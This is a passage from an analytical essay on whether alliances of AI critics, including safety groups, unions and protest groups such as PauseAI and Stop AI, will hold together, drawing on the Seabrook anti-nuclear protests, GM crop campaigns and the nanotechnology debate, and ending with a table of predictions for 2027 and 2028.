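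On June 18 Demand Progress sent its letter to the leaders of Congress with the support of more than 130 groups (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). Four large unions signed, but no construction union did. Other signers included Public Citizen, Food & Water Watch and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography. The AI Now Institute, which had mostly kept its distance from the safety camp, signed alongside the Alliance for Secure AI.

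The deal did not separate the safety camp from the rest of the alliance, as it should have if deals split alliances by giving some members what they want at others' expense. This was probably because safety groups also stood to lose state laws. California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on the most advanced models, and Bullock expected states to pass stronger ones by 2029. Refusing also carried little risk, because the draft was an opening bid and the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a broader ban. The organic businesses of 2016, by contrast, had faced a finished bill that most of the Senate supported.

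Some of the groups had also worked together recently. In May the Future of Life Institute had signed a letter on workers and AI led by several labor-oriented groups, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). That may have made the June letter easier to organize, but many of the signers would have opposed the draft anyway.

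### The second offer

Bullock had suggested that the federal law replace only the three state laws on catastrophic risk. He predicted that most safety groups would then support it or stay neutral, and that some child safety advocates would too.

Obernolte and Trahan came close to that in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that states could impose no new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or reports of dangerous incidents. Laws protecting children and rules on how businesses use AI would remain. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce halt work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the government would have to make its case again.

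Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Leicht welcomed the changes, as did Encode, the youth organization he had praised as a model for narrow campaigning. *What They're Saying*, a list from Lori Trahan's office, includes them among the supporters and quotes nine organizations, none of them a union. Because the office was collecting praise, the list can't show that unions opposed the bill, but it does show that some safety advocates were willing to make a deal.

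Labor had less to gain from the new version because it left out the draft's section on work, which would have required employers to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The new version also threatened fewer of the state laws that unions cared about. A union might reasonably have ignored the new version rather than fight the safety groups that liked it.

The safety camp was itself divided. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson noted that the act had dropped the three-year limit on preemption, so states would lose their powers permanently. They would also lose them immediately, although the federal auditing system might take years to set up. Food-label campaigners had made the same complaint in 2016, when Vermont's rule ended long before the national one began. Carson also objected that companies would decide for themselves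 whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed its risks.

The bill went to two House committees in July and had not reached a vote by the end of November. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had still not released the full text.

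A federal floor would remove most of the critics' reasons to quarrel, since nobody would have to give up a stronger state law to get the audits. It would also remove much of the industry's reason to accept a deal, because companies wanted one set of rules and could still face fifty. Supporters would need to offer the companies something else or find enough votes to pass the bill without their support. The Democrats' new House majority makes the second option more plausible, but the bill would still have to pass the Senate and get past President Trump.

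### Working with Anthropic

The AI safety camp's longest-running argument about deals is over Anthropic, a company that some of its members helped create. Anthropic offers people in the camp jobs, access to powerful models, money for policy campaigns and support for some of the laws they want, such as California's 2025 law on advanced models, which it endorsed that year.

Those who see the company as a cautious competitor argue that less careful companies would take its place if it alone stopped. This is close to Siri's reasoning about the dunes, and it also rests on a prediction nobody can test. Others in the camp reply that each new competitor speeds up the race, and that a company with investors will eventually behave like any other.

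On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published The MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Three years earlier the center had persuaded Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to sign its one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. The organizers now accused his company of racing to build what it warned about. They also cited its decision that February to drop its commitments to pause even if its rivals kept going. The statement came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

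The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures on the statement within a week. The Next Web reported in November that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. Some of them presumably agree only that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings. Like the 2007 letter about DuPont, the statement brought together people who had rarely been on the same side.

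The statement is harder to call a split, because the safety camp had disagreed about Anthropic for years, and people who signed can still support the same bills as people who take its money. A break would be more likely if campaigners made refusing that money a condition of working together. To refuse it, the Public First network would have had to find $40 million elsewhere in an election year, while a professor can sign a statement without giving up much.

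## Do disputes over tactics break alliances?

Critics who want the same thing from a company or government may disagree about whether to break the law to get it. In the late 1970s this disagreement split the best-known American alliance against nuclear power. European opponents of genetically modified crops repeatedly broke the law, but their movement did not split.

### The Clamshell Alliance

Fifteen citizens' groups formed the Clamshell Alliance in July 1976, soon after federal regulators approved two reactors for Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, as The Harvard Crimson reported the following spring. Local opponents had already tried the courts, the regulators and a vote at a town meeting. The alliance planned to copy the occupation at Wyhl, and wanted each attempt to be ten times the size of the last. "If they arrest 200, we'll come back with 2,000," said Guy Chichester, a carpenter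 and co-founder, according to the Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action*.

The plan worked for a while. Police arrested 18 people on August 1 and 180 three weeks later. On April 30, 1977, about 2,000 people walked onto the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. Hundreds refused to pay bail, so the state held them in National Guard armories for almost two weeks, where they spent much of their time in meetings. Over the next year, about three dozen similar alliances formed around the country, according to *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 1986), a study based on interviews, documents and Downey's own attendance at the Alliance's meetings.

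The Alliance made decisions by consensus, so a proposal passed only if nobody blocked it. Members could block for serious reasons of principle, and people with smaller doubts could stand aside. Local groups discussed each proposal and sent spokespeople to a coordinating committee, but the spokespeople could not make decisions themselves, so a new idea took at least two months to be approved. Meetings had a "vibes-watcher", who monitored the mood and whether men were doing all the talking.

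By May 1978 more than 5,000 people had trained for a fourth occupation. Then Tom Rath, the state's attorney general, offered the Alliance the site for a legal rally, provided everyone left afterward. The offer appealed to people in Seabrook, some of whom had received threats for agreeing to let occupiers camp on their land, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former member of the Alliance's staff. The coordinating committee accepted the offer without consulting all the local groups because there was no time.

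About 20,000 people came to the rally that June, including many residents who would have stayed away from anything illegal. It was much bigger than any of the occupations, but it did not stop construction. Members who had wanted to occupy the site formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy and accused the committee of breaking the Alliance's rules.

The following January, a congress of the Alliance failed to pass any of 55 proposals. In March 1979, more than 150 members spent a weekend discussing how to make decisions and agreed that a 90 percent majority could settle a question when consensus failed. Downey, who was there, describes members cheering and hugging.

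The new rule didn't help for long. In June the dissidents proposed an occupation in which people would cut the fences and wear helmets and gas masks. Their opponents argued that cutting a fence was violent and that protective clothing would provoke the police. Neither side could get 90 percent support. The Alliance agreed to endorse the occupation if a separate organization ran it, so the dissidents set up the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook.

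About 3,000 people tried to enter the site that October, and 400 police officers drove them back with tear gas, water cannon and clubs. A second attempt in May 1980, with 1,800 people against 900 police, also failed. The original alliance did no better on its own, drawing only several hundred people to a June 1979 rally that left it in debt.

Downey writes that both organizations had disbanded by the end of 1981. According to NH Radical History, hundreds of people climbed the fences on ladders in new protests later in the decade, and the Alliance faded away only after the 1988 presidential election. Downey did his last interviews in 1982, so he could not have known about a later revival.

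### Three accounts of the split

Steven Barkan described the Alliance's difficulties in a 1979 article, *Strategic, Tactical, and Organizational Dilemmas of the Protest Movement Against Nuclear Power*, which covers events up to 1978. He thought the underlying problem was that the Alliance never had enough people to block construction, so it depended on public sympathy. The tactics that won sympathy, such as a legal rally, angered its most committed members.

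Downey replied that the Alliance was weak partly by choice. Its members believed that industry and government used nuclear power to dominate ordinary people, and they wanted an organization in which nobody dominated anyone. That ruled out violence and, for many members, majority votes. They valued consensus and nonviolence for their own sake, so they could not easily abandon these methods when they stopped working.

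In *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991), the historian Barbara Epstein puts more weight on leadership. In her account, the Alliance had leaders, mainly its founders and experienced organizers, but would not admit it. Members had never authorized these leaders to make quick decisions and had no regular way to hold them to account, so when the committee accepted Rath's offer, it seemed to be seizing power.

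The breakaway coalition's failure supports one of Barkan's points. The coalition made decisions by a 75 percent majority instead of consensus and was willing to cut fences, but it could not get onto the site. The police had learned from 1977, and a few thousand people were not enough. This doesn't refute Downey, who was trying to explain why the members fell out rather than why they lost.

Decision-making was only part of the problem. The members fixed the rule in March but still split in June over whether to cut fences, which they had been arguing about for at least two years. *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* (1977), an article in the anarchist newspaper *Fifth Estate*, quotes a Boston organizer as saying "Cutting a fence is an act of violence". Its writers had already stopped working with the Alliance once over its attitude to property. The disagreement did less damage while the occupations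 were growing.

All three accounts focus mostly on causes inside the Alliance. Kretschmer, who studies why activist groups split, cites Deborah Balser's comparison of four cases, which found that outside pressure can also divide a group. Rath's offer is a good example, whatever he intended. Members who cared most about public support and members who cared most about occupying the site had been able to back the same plan until the offer made them choose between those priorities.

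### Pulling up crops in Britain and France

Opponents of modified crops in Britain and France did far more damage to property than cutting a fence does. British activists wrecked many field trials from the late 1990s on, often at night and anonymously, but sometimes openly. In 1998 a campaign called genetiX snowball invited people to pull up a few plants in daylight and give their names. In July 1999 Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain and a former government minister, went into a Norfolk field with 27 others and destroyed modified maize. They argued that they were protecting neighboring crops from pollen, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage the following year.

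In France, farmers led direct action against genetically modified crops. José Bové and other members of the Confédération paysanne spoiled modified maize seed at a Novartis site in January 1998. In 2003 activists founded the Faucheurs volontaires, or volunteer reapers, and several thousand people eventually signed up to destroy crops openly and face the courts.

These actions caused arguments. Bové upset some sympathetic scientists in 1999 when he helped destroy experimental rice at a public research center in Montpellier. In 2010 activists uprooted modified vines at a public institute in Colmar, even though its researchers had planned the trial with a local committee. But neither country's movement broke up over crop destruction as the Clamshell Alliance did over whether to cut fences.

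The best explanation is that these campaigners did not have to agree on a plan. Greenpeace could pull up maize while Friends of the Earth lobbied ministers, and neither needed the other's permission. The Clamshell Alliance tried the same arrangement in June 1979, when it endorsed an occupation that others would run, but by then its members had spent a year accusing one another of betrayal.

The targets were also easier. A dozen people could ruin a trial plot before the police arrived, but an occupation of Seabrook needed thousands, so the militants there could not go ahead without the moderates.

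Many campaigners also believed that pollen from the crops would contaminate nearby fields, so they saw pulling up the plants as removing the danger, while cutting a fence at Seabrook only got people nearer to the danger. The European campaign was also succeeding, at least with supermarkets and governments, which gave its members less reason to blame one another. Two countries and one American alliance are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

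### Do radicals help moderates?

Allies who argue about tactics are often arguing about the radical flank effect, the way militants help or hurt the moderates in their movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines made the classic case that militants can help. He tracked donations from outside supporters to the main American civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. In the second half of the 1960s, some groups turned to Black Power and riots broke out in many cities. The militant groups lost outside income, while moderate ones such as the National Urban League gained a great deal of it, much of it from foundations and corporations. Haines concluded that the militants had frightened wealthy donors into supporting moderates they had previously neglected.

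His evidence is mainly about timing, and donations to moderates might have grown anyway because the movement had just won major laws and become far better known. An experiment can deal with this problem by showing similar people different versions of the same movement.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group. The researchers varied the description of another group in the same movement, including whether its aims were radical and whether it used radical tactics such as destroying property.

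People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. Radical aims did not have this effect. The researchers' explanation is that participants identified more with the moderate group because it seemed less extreme next to people who destroy property.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, reduced support for the protesters' own movement. This is compatible with the 2022 finding if people can tell radical groups from the others. Participants in the 2022 experiments could do so easily, because the researchers had described the groups separately.

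Evidence from real protests supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so something else could have caused both changes. Transformer gives another British example, Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that it had failed. But researchers at Social Change Lab credit the group with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then used that attention to win policy changes.

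These studies measure donations and opinions, not whether organizations keep working together. If moderates benefit from the contrast, they have a reason to keep their distance in public. A split over tactics could then improve their reputation but drive away their most dedicated volunteers.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two groups in the AI safety camp separated over civil disobedience while both were still very small. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Holly Elmore runs a separate American organization, PauseAI US, which forbids breaking the law.

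Two activists involved in PauseAI wanted to use illegal but nonviolent protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two started Stop AI in 2024 and joined protests against OpenAI. One of them went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025, someone working on the group's legal defense served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater.

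That month Stop AI had a much worse internal dispute. Goldman reports that the other founder allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that he had threatened to kill people at its offices. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

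PauseAI and Stop AI cooperated again without settling their argument about the law. In March 2026 Elmore spoke at a legal "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco, and Stop AI took part too. Their arrangement is closer to the British campaign against genetically modified crops than to Seabrook, because each group has its own rules and neither needs the other's consent. But AI's critics have hardly tested it. Transformer estimated the crowd that day at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and a blockade by thousands would make it much harder for PauseAI to stay on good terms with its organizers.

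### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texas man with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

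AI safety groups quickly condemned the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI condemned it too. The people who cheered were mostly from outside the AI safety camp. Transformer quotes Reddit and Instagram users who joked about the firebomb or asked how to contribute to bail, some of them under what appeared to be their real names. It doesn't report any organization defending the attack.

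Both protest groups had to explain a connection to the suspect. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had also joined its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. After someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

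Critics of the movement treated the groups as one problem. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. Both could be right, since a peaceful group can still frighten someone who is not peaceful. But one defendant, who has not been convicted, is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

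A safety group had already dropped someone over violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. He has stayed active in the safety camp.

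The attack does not seem to have caused a new break between the groups. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but she thought it made nonviolent organizing more important. Nobody in either group had proposed anything like the attack, so the groups could condemn it without settling their disagreement about civil disobedience. It also didn't keep politicians away for long. Five months later, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at the Future of Life Institute's assembly in Washington.

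## How well the earlier cases predict AI alliances

Between about 2003 and 2006, many people expected nanotechnology to become the next GM controversy. The GM dispute was recent, and some of the same campaigners were already involved in nanotechnology. Within ten years, the forecast had clearly proved wrong. How it failed is relevant to anyone predicting AI alliances from earlier technologies.

### The next GM

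Some of the most worried people were scientists. In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology center at Rice University, told the House Science Committee that new technologies usually begin with a high "wow index". If their makers handle public concern badly, she said, "wow" can turn into "yuck" and then into "bankrupt", and she gave the GM food industry as an example. "Bankrupt" was an exaggeration, since American farmers were planting more modified seed every year. Colvin thought nanotechnology could avoid a similar backlash by following the Human Genome Project, which had set aside 3 to 5 percent of its budget for research on ethical and social questions.

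Critics of nanotechnology also expected a fight. In 2004 two researchers at the British think tank Demos warned that scientists "could be facing another public backlash", according to The Scientist. That July, officials told The Independent that Prince Charles was planning a campaign like his earlier one against GM crops. In November the ETC Group published a report on nanotechnology in farming, and GMWatch (2004), a site that opposes GM food, presented nano food as the next worry.

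The expectation was reasonable. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers, 2012) lists four ways the two technologies looked alike to policymakers. Scientists were unsure of the risks, people had ethical objections, both sides made wild claims about benefits and dangers, and campaigners already distrusted the industries involved.

Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues were more careful in *From Bio to Nano* (2006), which drew on interviews with ten leading figures from the GM debate. They wrote that the comparison between GM crops and nanotechnology "quickly breaks down" because GM crops are one kind of application, while nanotechnology is a label for many unrelated products. They added that British campaign groups had mostly followed public unease about GM crops instead of creating it. Greenpeace was unsure how to proceed after its first protest against a shipment of modified soybeans in 1996, and Friends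 of the Earth in Britain took up the issue only in 1998. If that is right, the number of campaigners interested in nanotechnology was a poor guide to how the public would react. Kearnes and colleagues thought nobody could reliably predict which technology would attract a society's wider worries, such as those about corporate power, but they advised governments to prepare for a controversy.

The expected public backlash against nanotechnology never came. Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011), in *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*, cite eleven surveys from North America, Europe and Japan in which about half of the respondents knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology. In most surveys that asked, more people expected the benefits to outweigh the risks than the reverse, though on average 44 percent were unsure. The main exception was France, where protesters called nanotechnology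 "totalitarian" and forced organizers to cancel several public debates.

### Why the forecast failed

Pidgeon and colleagues point to the lack of any accident big enough to keep nanotechnology in the news. The closest case was the 2010 recall of a German spray called NanoCover, but its toxicity apparently had nothing to do with the size of its particles.

Jaspers gives more credit to the European Union. The European Commission planned to spend €3.5 billion on nanotechnology between 2007 and 2013, so it had a strong reason to avoid another fight like the one over GM crops. It paid for safety research and public discussions early on, and the EU gradually added rules on nanomaterials to existing laws. Many companies accepted this because they also remembered the fight over GM. Campaign groups had few staff and little money for nanotechnology because they were still busy with GM crops and a new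 European law on chemicals. The GM controversy, which had led people to expect a similar one over nanotechnology, may therefore have helped to prevent it.

If Jaspers is right, the forecast was partly self-defeating, because officials believed it and acted on it. But the United States was slower to write rules for nanomaterials and had no mass campaign either, which suggests that a big controversy was never very likely. The comparison with the United States is imperfect because Americans had also objected less to GM food. Ronald Sandler and William Kay had argued that the GM analogy overstated the chance of a backlash, according to Foresight Institute's *Nanotech issues not like GMO controversy*. The sociologist Arie Rip, in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, used the term "folk theory" for insiders' belief that the GM deadlock would recur.

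### Four cases with people in common

Nuclear power, GM crops, nanotechnology, and cloning and life extension are a small, non-random sample. Historians study them because critics organized against them, so the sample leaves out technologies that met no organized opposition. The four cases can show how critics behave once they have organized, but not how often a new technology provokes them to organize. Nanotechnology is especially useful here because the campaign against it stayed small.

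The cases also influenced one another. The ETC Group and Friends of the Earth campaigned on both GM crops and nanotechnology, and European officials handled nanotechnology with GM in mind. Many of the participants remembered the previous case, so the four cases are much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

Four cases are also too few to separate the possible explanations, which outnumber them. Accidents, jobs, elections, nervous retailers and the breadth of the alliance all plausibly affected the results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, notes a similar difficulty, since the early nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

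### What is different about AI

**AI's builders warn about their own technology.** Mills Rodrigo quotes Sam Altman saying in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", and Elon Musk saying in 2024 that in a good outcome probably nobody would have a job. Scientists had warned about their own work before, as biologists did at Asilomar, but Monsanto did not tell farmers that its seeds might ruin them. Because of such warnings, AI's critics can cite insiders whom opponents can't easily dismiss as ignorant, such as the former Anthropic researcher who appeared with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. But the critics can also disagree about whether the companies' warnings are sincere or a form of advertising, a question that opponents of nuclear power never faced about utilities.

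**Some critics have industry money.** This has a precedent, since an oil executive helped to start Friends of the Earth, but he was not in the business that the group became best known for opposing. Anthropic has given $40 million to the AI safety camp's election network while building the technology the camp worries about. The network could lose this major donor for commercial reasons, even if its views and the case for them had not changed.

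Hundreds of millions of people have already used a chatbot, whereas half of the people in the nanotechnology surveys knew nothing about nanotechnology. European supermarkets could drop genetically modified ingredients without shoppers missing them, so a boycott did little harm to anyone except the seed companies. A boycott of AI would ask people to give up something they find useful. This difference matters less for a ban on superintelligence or a moratorium on new data centers, because neither would take away the chatbots people have now.

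AI threatens office jobs, whereas none of the four earlier controversies was mainly about machines replacing people. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Altman softened his predictions slightly in May 2026, but Mills Rodrigo notes that employers already cite AI when they cut labor costs, whether or not it can do the work. The people at risk include many who work for unions, newspapers and campaign groups, so critics of AI could gain allies that opponents of nuclear power never had.

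Earlier fights over automation may be a better guide to what office workers will do. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for protection from layoffs and better retirement benefits. Office workers' unions might likewise prefer a share of the gains to an alliance with people who want to stop AI altogether.

**AI changes within months.** A reactor took years to build, which gave its opponents time to find one another and argue. Leicht pointed out that the 2023 demand for a pause at the level of GPT-4 was soon obsolete. Hatz finds that the historical comparisons have changed too, with early studies often using the scientists of the 1940s and recent ones drawing more on later treaties and regulators. Hatz suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

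The critics are changing quickly too, so a forecast that treated each camp's concerns as fixed would already be unreliable. In October 2026 a progressive group threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026). In November online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies to halt further development (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They warned of "catastrophic" risks, language that until recently was used mostly by the AI safety camp.

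### Do the comparisons do more harm than good?

Some researchers think historical lessons mislead people about AI more than they inform them. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison sets expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Critics of the comparison also point out that AI is software, which is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

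People can also choose a comparison to suit a conclusion they have already reached. RAND, a research organization, observes that people already use comparisons to AI to justify proposals for governing it. Someone who dislikes regulation can cite nuclear power, which safety rules made more expensive, and someone who wants more regulation can cite asbestos.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are very different. It can supply concepts, warn people about plans that failed, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Governments negotiating over AI can learn from that failure. This is a good reason to study the history but a weaker reason to forecast from it, because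 a past failure shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) complains that people who say AI is too different for any precedent to apply can never lose the argument, because they can always imagine a future system powerful enough to make the comparison fail. AgentMa is criticizing predictions of catastrophe, but someone who dismisses Seabrook and Wyhl as precedents can argue the same way. A commenter on the essay answers that history can't settle some questions. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but nobody had a plausible account of how they could, so their record is weak evidence about whether AI will.

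The history of nuclear reactors can't show what an AI system will be able to do in 2028. The earlier cases are a better guide to how existing groups will treat one another, because unions, churches, donors and politicians have changed much less than AI has. A construction union's leader, for example, will still have to win the votes of members who want work. The comparison becomes less reliable if a disaster or mass unemployment changes those groups first. The nanotechnology forecast failed on a different question, whether a large controversy would begin at all, and one over AI already has.

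### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The table below lists five predictions, each based on a pattern from the earlier cases. Each prediction depends on a condition. If that condition does not arise, the prediction is untested and should not count as a success.

A prediction is also not very informative if someone who knew none of the history would have made it. The prediction about construction unions is the safest of the five and therefore the least informative. The prediction about deals is the riskiest. In June 2026 safety groups refused to trade state laws for federal audits, and they divided only over the narrower offer in July.

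The last row concerns the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a standing body of more than 50 organizations with a chief executive and an executive director. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, founder of Project Liberty. The coalition is a better test than the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which required only signatures.

| Pattern and earlier cases | Condition | Prediction for 2027 and 2028 | What would count against it |
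|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right unite to block a measure but split over a new law (state AI laws, cloning) | Congress takes up both kinds of bill | Critics on both sides oppose a broad ban on state AI laws, but back rival bills on age checks for chatbots | Sanders and Bannon endorse the same detailed AI bill and still support it when the House or Senate votes |
| Construction unions side with the builders (reactors, the permitting act) | Their members have work on the sites | None of the 14 unions in North America's Building Trades Unions endorses a national data center moratorium | One of them endorses it while spending on data center construction is still rising |
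| A deal splits allies (GM food labels) | Some allies gain, others lose a law they already have, and the bill looks likely to pass | At least one AI safety group supports the bill, and at least one union or consumer group campaigns against it | Safety groups, unions and consumer groups all take the same side in the final vote |
| Separate groups survive a dispute over tactics better than a single alliance does (GM crops, Seabrook) | More than 1,000 people join an illegal blockade of an AI company or data center | PauseAI US stays out of the blockade but still joins legal marches with groups that took part | PauseAI US refuses to march with those groups |
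| Paid staff help a coalition last (unions and environmentalists in Wisconsin) | Donors keep paying for the staff | The Pro-Human AI Coalition keeps most of its present members until the end of 2028 | It closes or loses more than half of them while it still has money |
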